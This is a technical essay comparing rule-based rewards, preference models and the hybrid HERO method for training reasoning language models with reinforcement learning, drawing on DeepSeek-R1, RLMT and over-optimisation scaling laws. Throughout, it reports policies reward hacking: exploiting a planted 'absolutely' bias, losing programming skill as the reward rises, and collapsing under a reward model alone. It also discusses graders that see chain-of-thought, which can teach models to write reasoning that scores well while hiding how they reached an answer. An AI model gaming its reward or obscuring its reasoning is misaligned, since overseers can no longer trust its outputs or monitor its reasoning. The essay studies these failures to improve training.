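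DeepSeek used no learned reward model to score either results or steps on these problems. It had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

The report includes no mathematics experiment to support that observation. One would be useful, because *DeepSeekMath*, from the same company, had improved accuracy with a reward model a year earlier. The length of training may explain the change. Over millions of completions, the policy has many chances to stumble on something that a reward model overrates. (The experiments behind HERO include a collapse under a mathematics reward model.)

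Relying on rules also narrowed the training data. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and only later trained a grader for them.

### A formula for readable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added a hand-built term to the reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning}}$$

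This term lies between 0 and 1, and a correct answer is worth 1, so a correct completion never scores below a wrong one with the same format. For example, a correct completion with half its words in the wrong language gets 1.5, while a wrong one entirely in the right language gets 1. Sahoo's formula did not guarantee this. But if all 16 completions are wrong and have the same format, their scores differ only in the language term, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges even a difference of one or two percentage points.

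DeepSeek tested the term on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. Without the term, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning. Adding it kept the language consistent and left accuracy on mathematics about the same, but slightly lowered accuracy on programming. DeepSeek kept the term anyway, arguing that people prefer reasoning they can read, though it did not measure how strongly they prefer it. A formula was enough here because a program can tell which language a word belongs to, but a program has no comparable way to measure clarity.

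### Preferences from a language model

For open-ended requests, DeepSeek trained two reward models. The harmlessness model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model, a preference model, learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek introduces both as a way to capture human preferences, but DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose language model, judged the helpfulness pairs.

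DeepSeek took V3's instructions from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to difficult user requests. V3 had to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it, correct any mistakes, and then weigh helpfulness, relevance and concision. It had to choose one of five verdicts, from one response being significantly better, through a tie, to the other being significantly better. DeepSeek collected four verdicts on each pair and kept only the pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. It also made sure that the preferred and rejected responses were similar in length across the dataset, so that the preference model would not simply learn to favour long ones.

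To offset V3's sensitivity to order, DeepSeek randomly ordered the two responses before each of the four verdicts. This helps, but if the shuffles are independent, the responses appear in the same order all four times in one case out of eight.

The filter removes much of the noise, but it also removes pairs whose responses are close in quality. During reinforcement learning, the preference model had to score several completions from the same policy for the same request, many of them presumably about equally good. Its training data contained few such pairs. The training pairs also came only from non-reasoning questions, so the model was not trained to distinguish good derivations from bad ones.

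People contributed to R1 mainly through examples. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human annotation to create supervised training examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. R1 is therefore evidence about a preference model trained on another model's judgements. Experts' judgements might have produced a better preference model, depending on how well the experts agreed.

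### The last 400 steps

R1's final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. Mathematics, code and logic problems kept their rule-based rewards throughout. DeepSeek added open-ended requests and the preference scores only for the last 400 steps, because it found that training on those scores for longer may lead to reward hacking. A graph in the supplement shows the reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls.

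DeepSeek blames systematic errors in the helpfulness model. The graph shows that training for helpfulness can damage programming, which matters to anyone who trains one policy for both, but it is weaker evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense. The preference model was meant to score helpfulness, and DeepSeek doesn't report whether people found the responses in that run less helpful. The policy could have become more helpful while getting worse at programming.

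The final round as DeepSeek actually ran it raised scores on chat benchmarks sharply and did no visible harm to mathematics or programming:

| Benchmark | Before the final round | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6 | 65.9 |

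An earlier round of reinforcement learning without preference scores had raised the AlpacaEval score by about 6 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by about 4, so most of the later improvement in chat probably came from the last 400 steps.

However, Arena-Hard is not an independent test of that improvement, because the helpfulness model was trained on judgments that V3 made using Arena-Hard's judging instructions. The judge on the benchmark was a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, but DeepSeek followed the benchmark's original procedure, and in both cases the judge was given only the final summary of R1's answer, not the reasoning before it.

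Human votes are a better check. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models. A week after its release, R1 shared first place there in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. People liked R1's answers, but we can't tell from the votes how much of that was due to the preference scores.

### Why more training can make a preference score worse

DeepSeek stopped early to try to avoid a decline that researchers had already studied and named *over-optimisation*. Beyond some point, training that raises the learned score lowers the quality that the score stands for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats this as a special case of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model and used its scores as a stand-in for true quality, which they tracked while a policy trained on an imperfect copy of that model.

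The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The curve they fitted is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the same measure of drift from the starting model as in the Tülu team's objective, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model's size and how much data it learned from. The score peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where its derivative, $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, is zero. It returns to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times as far out. The policy has therefore lost everything it gained once KL reaches $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak, whatever the constants are.

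The reward model's quality has a large effect in this formula. If a better one raised $\alpha/\beta$ from 2 to 3, the peak would move from a KL of 7.4 to one of 55, and with $\beta$ unchanged it would be 2.7 times as high. A developer can't work out from the formula how many comparisons to collect. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they found no explicit law for its effect. The gold scores also came from a model, so the curve measures how far one model's scores depart from another's, and people might disagree with both.

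Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues studied methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores and found that the same formula fitted well, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. DeepSeek's length-matched pairs are a similar precaution against only one known bias.

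The remaining option is early stopping, and the 400-step limit is a form of it. R1's objective did include a KL penalty, but at least in the first round, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. A penalty applied this way slows the policy's drift without limiting how far it can eventually go.

### A preference score as the whole reward

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). The policy writes its reasoning and then a response, and a preference model, rather than an answer checker, scores the response. The policy learns to reason better only because some lines of reasoning lead to responses with higher scores.

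The team trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Most runs began with about 6,000 examples of reasoning and responses written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reinforcement learning then used about 7,500 real user requests from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. GRPO, with eight completions per request and 120 steps, gave better results than PPO or DPO. The paper defines the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation.

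The preference model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Bhaskar and colleagues write that RLMT uses reward models trained on human preference data, but they don't describe how Skywork's data was labeled. The paper on Skywork's next version has "human-AI synergy" in its title, so that version's labels probably didn't all come from people.

In their abstract, Bhaskar and colleagues report gains of 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks. The comparison is with models that had the same training without the reasoning. Since the preference model was the same on both sides, these gains measure what reasoning adds, and they say nothing about whether a preference model is a good reward. The average scores on the three benchmarks make it possible to separate the two effects:

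| Starting model | Examples only, no reasoning | Examples only, reasoning | After RL, no reasoning | After RL, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen base | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Training on the preference score added 15 to 25 points, much more than reasoning did. For the two base models, the reasoning version was already ahead before reinforcement learning, and its lead shrank during training. Only the instruction-tuned models learned to make more of their reasoning. (One of the three benchmarks, WildBench, runs from −100 to 100 and the others from 0 to 100, so the averages are rough.)

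The choice of preference model made a large difference. When the team retrained the Llama base model with the newer Skywork version, the reasoning policy's average rose from 35.4 to 39.0. With ArmoRM, a popular reward model that the team considers weaker, the average was 14.8, only about 3 points higher than before reinforcement learning. Training on a random sample of the Tülu team's prompts, which included many mathematics problems and attempts to get around safety training, also lowered the average, to 25.5.

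However, reinforcement learning with the better preference model, the newer Skywork version, lowered the reasoning policy's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, from 61.1% to 47.7%. With the older version, the score was 61.7%. The team concludes that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat, which was true on two other tests but not on MMLU-Redux.

The paper also contains a rare contrast between a preference model and a formula. Other researchers had trained the same base models on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a response shares with a reference text. The figures below are averages over the three chat benchmarks and one for creative writing, for models that began reinforcement learning without any examples:

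| Base model | BLEU reward | Preference model, no reasoning | Preference model, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 11.6 | 19.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen | 19.7 | 30.3 | 35.3 |

(The paper prints 30.2 for the last entry, which doesn't match the four scores beside it.) Models trained with the preference model score much higher, even without reasoning. Different teams trained the models, so the reward may not be the only difference between them. A larger problem is that language models judged all four benchmarks, and their judgements may resemble the preference model's.

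### Whether the benchmarks share the preference model's biases

If a benchmark's judge overrates the same things as the preference model, over-optimisation looks like progress. The team took some precautions against this. Two of the chat benchmarks correct for length or style, and WildBench's judge follows a human-reviewed checklist for each request. Still, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did much of the judging, and several results suggest that the problem remains.

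Training on the preference score changed the style of the responses in ways few readers would ask for. Responses from the Llama base model with reasoning became about 170 words longer. The share that ended with an offer to continue the conversation rose by 23 percentage points, and the share that contained self-praise, such as "comprehensive", rose by 22. Without reasoning, these shares rose less (by 18 and 11 points), but the responses gained more than twice as many bullet points. Benchmark scores rose during the same training, so the judges either didn't penalize these changes or gave enough credit for other improvements to outweigh them.

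On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response obeys simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the same training made every reasoning model worse. The Llama base model fell from 56.0% to 36.4% and the instruction-tuned one from 72.3% to 57.1%. The two Qwen models fell by 10 and 6 points. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the preference model, which has difficulty telling whether a response has followed such an instruction, although a rule could check this easily.

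The team also had people rank responses to 50 WildBench requests without knowing which model wrote them. The paper's wording suggests that team members did the ranking themselves. The Llama base model trained with reasoning beat its counterpart trained without reasoning 62% of the time, and beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size, 60% of the time. With only 50 requests, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so neither result rules out a tie.

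In a third comparison in the same data, people preferred the 70-billion-parameter model's response to that of the small model without reasoning 60% of the time, although the judge on WildBench gave the large model 16.3 points and the small one 33.2. This could also be chance, but it is what we would expect if the judge and the preference model overrated the same style. The large model's responses were much shorter, and the team noticed that raters sometimes preferred shorter responses, for example on mathematics questions.

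A policy can quickly find a flaw in its reward. In one experiment, the team planted a flaw by raising the score of any response containing the word "absolutely" by half a standard deviation. The share of the reasoning policy's responses containing the word rose from 1% at the start to 15% after 40 steps and 96% after 70. The policy without reasoning took longer, reaching 19% after 70 steps and 95% by step 100. Ordinary RLMT training lasts 120 steps, which is long enough for the policy to exploit any error in the preference model that is as easy to find and as well rewarded as this one.

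### What happened to mathematics

The four reasoning models improved at mathematics during reinforcement learning with the preference model, gaining between 0.6 and 4.6 points on MATH-500, a selection from the MATH problems. Bhaskar and colleagues contrast this with earlier preference methods, which had lowered scores on the same test. For the instruction-tuned models, however, the gain at most restored what they had lost in training on the Gemini examples. Llama scored 45.2% as Meta released it, 40.6% after that training and 45.2% again after reinforcement learning. Qwen fell from 74.6% to 62.6% and recovered only to 65.0%. Reasoning gave no consistent advantage on this test, and the instruction-tuned Llama model scored higher without it (50.6%).

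The team then tried both kinds of reward on one policy. Batches of chat requests, scored by the preference model, alternated with batches of mathematics problems, scored by an answer checker. The results for the Llama base model with reasoning were:

| Reinforcement learning on | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (examples only) | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
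| Chat and mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

Every run had 120 steps, so the mixed run spent only about half as many steps on each subject. It still achieved nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and most of the improvement on WildBench. A policy can evidently learn from a preference model and an answer checker in the same run without one interfering with the other, at least over 120 steps.

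R1's final round also used rules to score problems that have an answer and learned scores for requests that don't. But a preference model in the continuous reward channel would have to score solutions to problems that the checker also marks. Neither team tried that, and neither preference model had much relevant training. DeepSeek's was trained only on non-reasoning questions, and Bhaskar and colleagues describe theirs as trained largely on general chat.

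### Whether a judge should read the reasoning

Both teams also kept the reasoning out of the helpfulness score. DeepSeek applied its helpfulness model only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with R1's reasoning, but applied its harmlessness model to the reasoning as well. When Bhaskar and colleagues tried using the preference model to score the reasoning together with the response, the policy's average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. They suspect that the preference model is poorly calibrated for reasoning, which is plausible because rough working looks quite unlike a finished response.

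A better preference model might fix that, but letting any judge read the reasoning also raises a safety objection. OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning on September 29, 2026. They recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. If the reward depends on the reasoning, training can teach the policy to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that shows how it reached its answer.

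OpenAI's practice has not always matched this. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses how graders mistakenly scored the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. These graders were language models whose scores fed into the reward, so OpenAI has also trained on the judgments of learned models. The company published an analysis of whether the mistake had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer from Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with it.

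This restriction is less of an obstacle for mathematics than it seems, because R1 writes out its reasoning, with false starts and corrections, and then a separate solution for the reader. In its instructions for creating the training examples, DeepSeek asked for solutions that include the key steps leading to the answer. An expert or a preference model could grade the solution for soundness and clarity without seeing the reasoning. But such a judge can't tell whether R1 reached its answer by the derivation it presents, or guessed the answer and found the derivation afterwards.

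## HERO: a learned score kept within limits set by an answer checker

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) used a learned score on problems that an answer checker also marked, which neither DeepSeek nor the Princeton team did. In its method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), a reward model grades solutions to mathematics problems, but the grade cannot override the checker's result. The team, from Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, released the paper in October 2025 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2026. In the paper's experiments, HERO outperformed either the checker or the reward model alone. However, the reward model had learned from right and wrong answers, not from human preferences.

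### Rescaling the scores within each verdict

For each prompt, the checker first splits the completions into those it accepts and those it rejects. The reward model scores all of them. HERO then stretches the scores within each part to fill a narrow range, which lies around 0 for rejected completions and around 1 for accepted ones:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if rejected} \\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if accepted} \end{cases}$$

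Here $s$ is the reward model's score, $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the same part, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For problems whose answers are easy to check, the team set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05. Rejected completions then receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

Take a group of four with two right answers and two wrong ones:

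| Completion | Checker | Reward model's score | HERO's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 6 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| B | right | 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| C | wrong | 5 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| D | wrong | 1 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

The reward model alone would rank C above B. With the checker alone, the advantages would be 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the learned score changes each advantage in this group by only about 0.1.

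A year earlier, the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) had bounded a learned score in a similar way, with a reward of $\sigma(ks) + (v - 1)$, where $v$ is the checker's 0 or 1, $k$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Right answers earn between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0, so right answers always earn more, but the gap can be tiny. If $\sigma(ks)$ were 0.95 for A and C and 0.05 for B and D, the advantages would be 1.41 for A, 0.07 for B, −0.07 for C and −1.41 for D. The policy would learn almost nothing from the difference between B, which is right, and C, which is wrong. HERO with a range of 0.05 always leaves a gap of at least 0.9 between right and wrong answers. It also doesn't depend on the unknown constant in Bradley-Terry scores, as the squeezed score does.

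### When every completion is wrong

Suppose instead that the checker rejects all four completions and the reward model scores them 5, 3, 2 and 1. HERO turns these scores into rewards of 0.05, 0, −0.025 and −0.05. These are tiny compared with the reward for a right answer, but GRPO usually divides by their standard deviation, which is only about 0.037, so the resulting advantages are 1.52, 0.17, −0.51 and −1.18.

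The raw scores 5, 3, 2 and 1 would have given exactly the same advantages. HERO's rescaling only shifts the scores and multiplies them by a constant, and GRPO's standardisation undoes both. In a group where the checker returns a single verdict, HERO is therefore the same as training on the reward model alone. A range of 0.5 or 0.001 would make no difference. (Software often adds a small constant to the standard deviation, as in the formula that Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, print. The cancellation is then not quite exact, but a constant far below 0.037 hardly matters.)

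Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the limit would work as intended. The advantages in the all-wrong group would be about 0.056, 0.006, −0.019 and −0.044, at most about a tenth of those in the mixed group. Even then, the policy could not learn how much better the best failure was, because the highest score in a part always becomes 0.05 and the lowest −0.05, whether the reward model scored them four points apart or a thousandth of a point apart.

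Tao and colleagues do not print the formula for the advantage. They say they used GRPO and cite *DeepSeekMath*, whose version includes the division.

### A difficulty weight that the division cancels

HERO has one more step, which should make the policy learn more from difficult prompts. It multiplies the reward by

$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min}) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma)}}$$

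where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for the prompt and $\bar\sigma$ is a running average of that quantity. The team treats widely spread scores as a sign of a challenging, informative prompt. In the main text the weight runs from 0.5 to 2 with a slope $k$ of 5. The appendix gives 0.4 to 3 with a slope of 6. With the first set of values, a prompt with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25, and one with a spread a full point above average gets 1.99.

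All completions for the same prompt share the same weight $w$, so standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it, and the step as printed has no effect. The ICLR version titles this step "advantage reweighting", but its equation applies the weight to the reward, and the paper does not discuss the cancellation. The weight would have an effect if the team's software multiplied the advantages after the division or skipped the division. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) lists some of the GRPO variants that change this part of the formula, including Dr. GRPO.

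The paper nevertheless reports that the weight raised average accuracy on four ordinary mathematics tests from 60.8% to 62.0%, and accuracy on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems with awkward answers, from 69.4% to 73.2%. If the two HardVerify-Math results are independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 4 points, so the 3.8-point gain could easily be chance. Either the training differed from the printed equation, or the weight had no effect and the gain was due to chance.

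### How often the checker and the reward model are wrong

HERO uses the checker to split the answers and the reward model to rank them within each part, so the errors of both matter. The team measured these errors on HardVerify-Math, where right answers come in forms that a program has trouble recognising, such as solutions listed in a different order. Three language models each answered all 250 problems, giving 750 answers to mark. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, produces a score rather than a verdict, so the team counted an answer as accepted if its score reached a threshold.

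| Marker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict checker in the verl training software | 89.9% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify library | 61.4% | 1.6% |
| verl's own version of Math-Verify | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to compare answers | 50.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 8.3% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 26.2% | 23.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 37.6% | 18.1% |

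The best checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected nearly a third of the right ones. At a low threshold, the reward model accepted almost all the right answers but also nearly half of the wrong ones. At threshold 7, it accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones than the best checker. The reward model is therefore a poor substitute for a good checker, but it can identify right answers that the checker rejects.

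HERO can use this ability only in some groups. When the checker rejects every answer in a group, a right answer in an unusual format can get the highest score and the largest advantage. In a mixed group, the same answer can score at most 0.05. Suppose the checker accepts one completion in four and wrongly rejects another, which the reward model scores highest among the rejected. Its advantage is then about −0.45, compared with −0.58 under the checker alone, so the policy still learns to avoid it, only slightly less strongly. HERO scores every rejected answer below every accepted one, which places right answers above wrong ones only as far as the checker is correct.

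The paper is not entirely clear about which checker the team trained with. The results table lists verl's version, but the baseline description and the appendix suggest it was the library, which rejected almost twice as many right answers in this test.

### Results on Qwen3-4B

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, an open base model with four billion parameters. The team first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, because reinforcement learning directly from the base model was unstable. They then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 problems from the OpenMathReasoning collection, with eight completions per prompt. Separate runs used easy-to-verify problems, hard-to-verify problems, and an equal mixture.

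Four of the tests have answers that a checker can mark: MATH-500, AMC, Minerva and Olympiad. For the two hard-to-verify tests, HardVerify-Math and about 750 problems from TextBookReasoning, GPT-4o judged whether the final answer matched the key. All figures are percentages:

| Training problems | Reward | Easy tests, average | HardVerify-Math | TextBookReasoning | Hard tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
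| None (starting model) | – | 48.2 | 50.8 | 43.3 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 57.2 | 52.0 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Checker | 58.3 | 61.0 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 | 59.3 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Checker | 47.4 | 58.4 | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 59.0 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
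| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 58.4 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| Mixed | Checker | 56.1 | 62.4 | 55.3 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 71.4 | 56.7 | 64.1 |

After training on easy-to-verify problems, the HERO policy outscored the policy trained on the checker's verdicts alone by 3.7 points on the easy tests and 9.2 on the hard ones. The two hard-test gaps, 12.2 points on HardVerify-Math and 6.2 on TextBookReasoning, are each more than twice their standard error if we treat the results as independent samples. HERO also did better on the training problems. The share of its answers that the checker accepted reached 0.75 to 0.78, against about 0.63 for the checker-trained policy, even though that policy was trained to maximise this share.

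Variation between training runs is harder to judge because the paper appears to report one run per setting. Its graph of MATH-500 accuracy during training gives some idea of the noise. All runs started from the same fine-tuned model, yet at step 0 the graph shows the checker run at 69.2% and the HERO run at 72.8%. The team describes HERO's lead over most of training as 4 to 8 points, but 3.6 of those points seem to have been there before training began.

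In the table, the checker-trained policy averaged 54.2 on the hard tests after training on hard-to-verify problems, well above the starting model's 47.1 and half a point above the reward model's result. On the easy tests it averaged 47.4, below the starting model's 48.2. Training on problems that the checker handles badly therefore improved the policy on the hard tests but hurt it on the easy ones. The paper's text mistakenly gives 47.4 as the hard-test average and calls it slightly below the starting model.

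"Hard to verify" is also a loose label for the training problems. The team generated a solution to each problem, ran the checker on it, and labeled the problem easy to verify if the solution passed and hard to verify if it failed. A solution can fail because its answer has an unusual format or because it is wrong, so the hard-to-verify set probably contains many problems that are merely difficult. That would help explain why HERO gained so much less there, since the checker contributes almost nothing when almost every completion fails.

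HERO had the best average in every comparison, but not the best result on every test. After training on hard-to-verify problems, the reward model alone scored 59.2% on HardVerify-Math and HERO scored 59.0%. The team repeated the experiments with OctoThinker-8B, a weaker open model. After easy-to-verify training, HERO scored 28.4% on HardVerify-Math, behind both the checker (31.6%) and the reward model (29.6%). It had the best hard-test average in that setting only because it did much better on TextBookReasoning.

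A comparison in the appendix makes HERO's advantage look smaller on mixed problems. The team prompted a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge answers simply right or wrong. Training on mixed problems with that reward produced averages of 58.0% on the easy tests and 63.3% on the hard tests, compared with HERO's 58.8% and 64.1%. Much of HERO's gain on mixed problems may therefore come from rewarding right answers that the less flexible rule-based checker missed, rather than from grading the quality of answers. With easy-to-verify training problems, HERO kept a lead of about 4 points on both averages.

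HERO also needs an extra model with seven billion parameters to read every completion, and the paper does not compare methods at equal compute. Singh and colleagues tested another graded reward, which scored the steps of a solution by sampling continuations from each point and counting how many reached the right answer. It led plain GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but trailed it by 7.8 points after the same training time. HERO generates no extra text, so its overhead should be far lower. When all completions in a group get the same verdict, Singh and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs less compute. They choose prompts that the policy will probably solve about half the time. This gained 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another for the same number of generated tokens, without any quality score.

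### Weighted sums, and grading the wrong answers

The results below are all for Qwen3-4B trained on easy-to-verify problems. For these smaller experiments, the paper's "hard-to-verify" column lists 73.2 for HERO, which is HERO's score on HardVerify-Math alone, not the 66.3 average.

| Reward | Easy tests, average | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, 0.1 on the checker | 57.6 | 60.2 |
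| Weighted sum, 0.5 on the checker | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 on the checker | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO, grading neither part | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| HERO, grading accepted answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| HERO, grading rejected answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| HERO, grading both | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| HERO, grading both, reward model of 72 billion parameters | 62.8 | 71.4 |

Simply adding the checker's verdict to the reward model's score did no better than using the checker alone. With a weight of $w$ on the checker and $1 - w$ on the score, a wrong completion beats a right one whenever its score is higher by more than $w/(1-w)$. This margin is 0.11 for a weight of 0.1, 1 for a weight of 0.5 and 9 for a weight of 0.9. Completion C in the earlier example, whose score was 3 points above B's, would beat B at the first two weights. Sahoo's sum had the same fault, although it used formulas instead of a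 reward model.

The sum with the largest weight on the checker did worst on the easy tests, so reversed rankings cannot be the whole explanation. (The team does not say whether it rescaled the scores before adding them, so the thresholds are only a guide.) When every completion in a group gets the same verdict, the checker adds the same amount to each, so a weighted sum and HERO produce identical advantages if GRPO divided by the standard deviation. Any systematic difference between them must then come from groups with mixed verdicts. Tao and colleagues credit much of HERO's success to the learning signal in all-right and all-wrong groups, but the weighted sums also had that signal.

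Their comparison of ranges has a similar difficulty. On easy-to-verify problems, widening the range from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the easy-test average from 62.0% to 59.4%. On mixed problems, 0.1 worked best. The team says wider ranges help when many groups have a single verdict, because they add variation within those groups. With the usual division, however, the range makes no difference in those groups and only changes how far the reward model can move the advantages in groups with both verdicts. The 2.6-point gap between the best and worst ranges on easy-to-verify problems is also most of HERO's 3.7-point lead over the checker, and the paper mentions no separate problems for choosing the range.

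Grading only the rejected completions added 2.0 points on the easy tests and 6.2 on HardVerify-Math, about twice the gains from grading only the accepted ones (0.9 and 3.0). This fits the idea that ranking the failures matters most, since a policy can gain more from a nearly right solution than from a slightly better version of a correct one. It is not firm evidence, because differences of 3 points between settings on 250 problems are within the noise. The version that graded neither group should have scored close to the checker baseline, but it scored about a point higher on both measures.

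### Why a more accurate reward model may not teach faster

Replacing the reward model with one ten times as large changed little. Scores rose 0.8 points on the easy tests and fell 1.8 points on HardVerify-Math. The team takes this as evidence that the gains come from HERO's way of combining the signals. The paper does not report whether the larger model ranked the policy's completions more accurately, so this result can't show whether accuracy matters.

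There is a theoretical reason to expect that accuracy may not be enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that a reward model ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on order. The speed of learning also depends on how far apart the scores are for outputs that the policy is likely to produce, which they measure by the variance

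$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

with $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, averaged over the prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times as high. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the learned score. A reward model can rank every possible output correctly and still give nearly the same score to everything the policy actually writes, and training on it will then be slow. The same reward model may work well for another policy whose outputs it separates more clearly.

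They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with general chat requests, using the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth in place of people. One reward kept the ground truth's ranking exactly but squeezed the scores together, so their variance was only 0.11. Another came from a reward model that ranked only 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. True quality rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward than with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, it rose more slowly even with the unsqueezed ground truth than with a learned reward model. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of which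 the team had designed to be accurate but slow to improve quality.

Accuracy still protects against reward hacking. Razin and colleagues note that in longer training, true quality levels off sooner under a learned reward and may fall.

Low variance would not slow HERO in the same way, because its rescaling stretches every part to the full range and the usual GRPO division then standardises the whole group. However, this also turns nearly tied scores into full-sized differences, whether or not those differences are meaningful. If a preference model trained on experts' comparisons gave several competent proofs almost the same score, the policy would learn slowly from it without rescaling, and would learn partly from noise with rescaling.

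### Collapse under the reward model alone

Tao and colleagues also trained policies on AceMath-7B-RM's score with no checker at all, using four sets of problems. On the two sets where a checker could easily mark the answers, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to between 75% and 80% and stayed there. On the hard-to-verify problems it collapsed:

| Step | Reward model's average score | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
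|---|---|---|
| 50 | rising | about 75% |
| 100 | over 30, up from below 5 at the start | below 20% |
| 150 | over 40 | about 0% |

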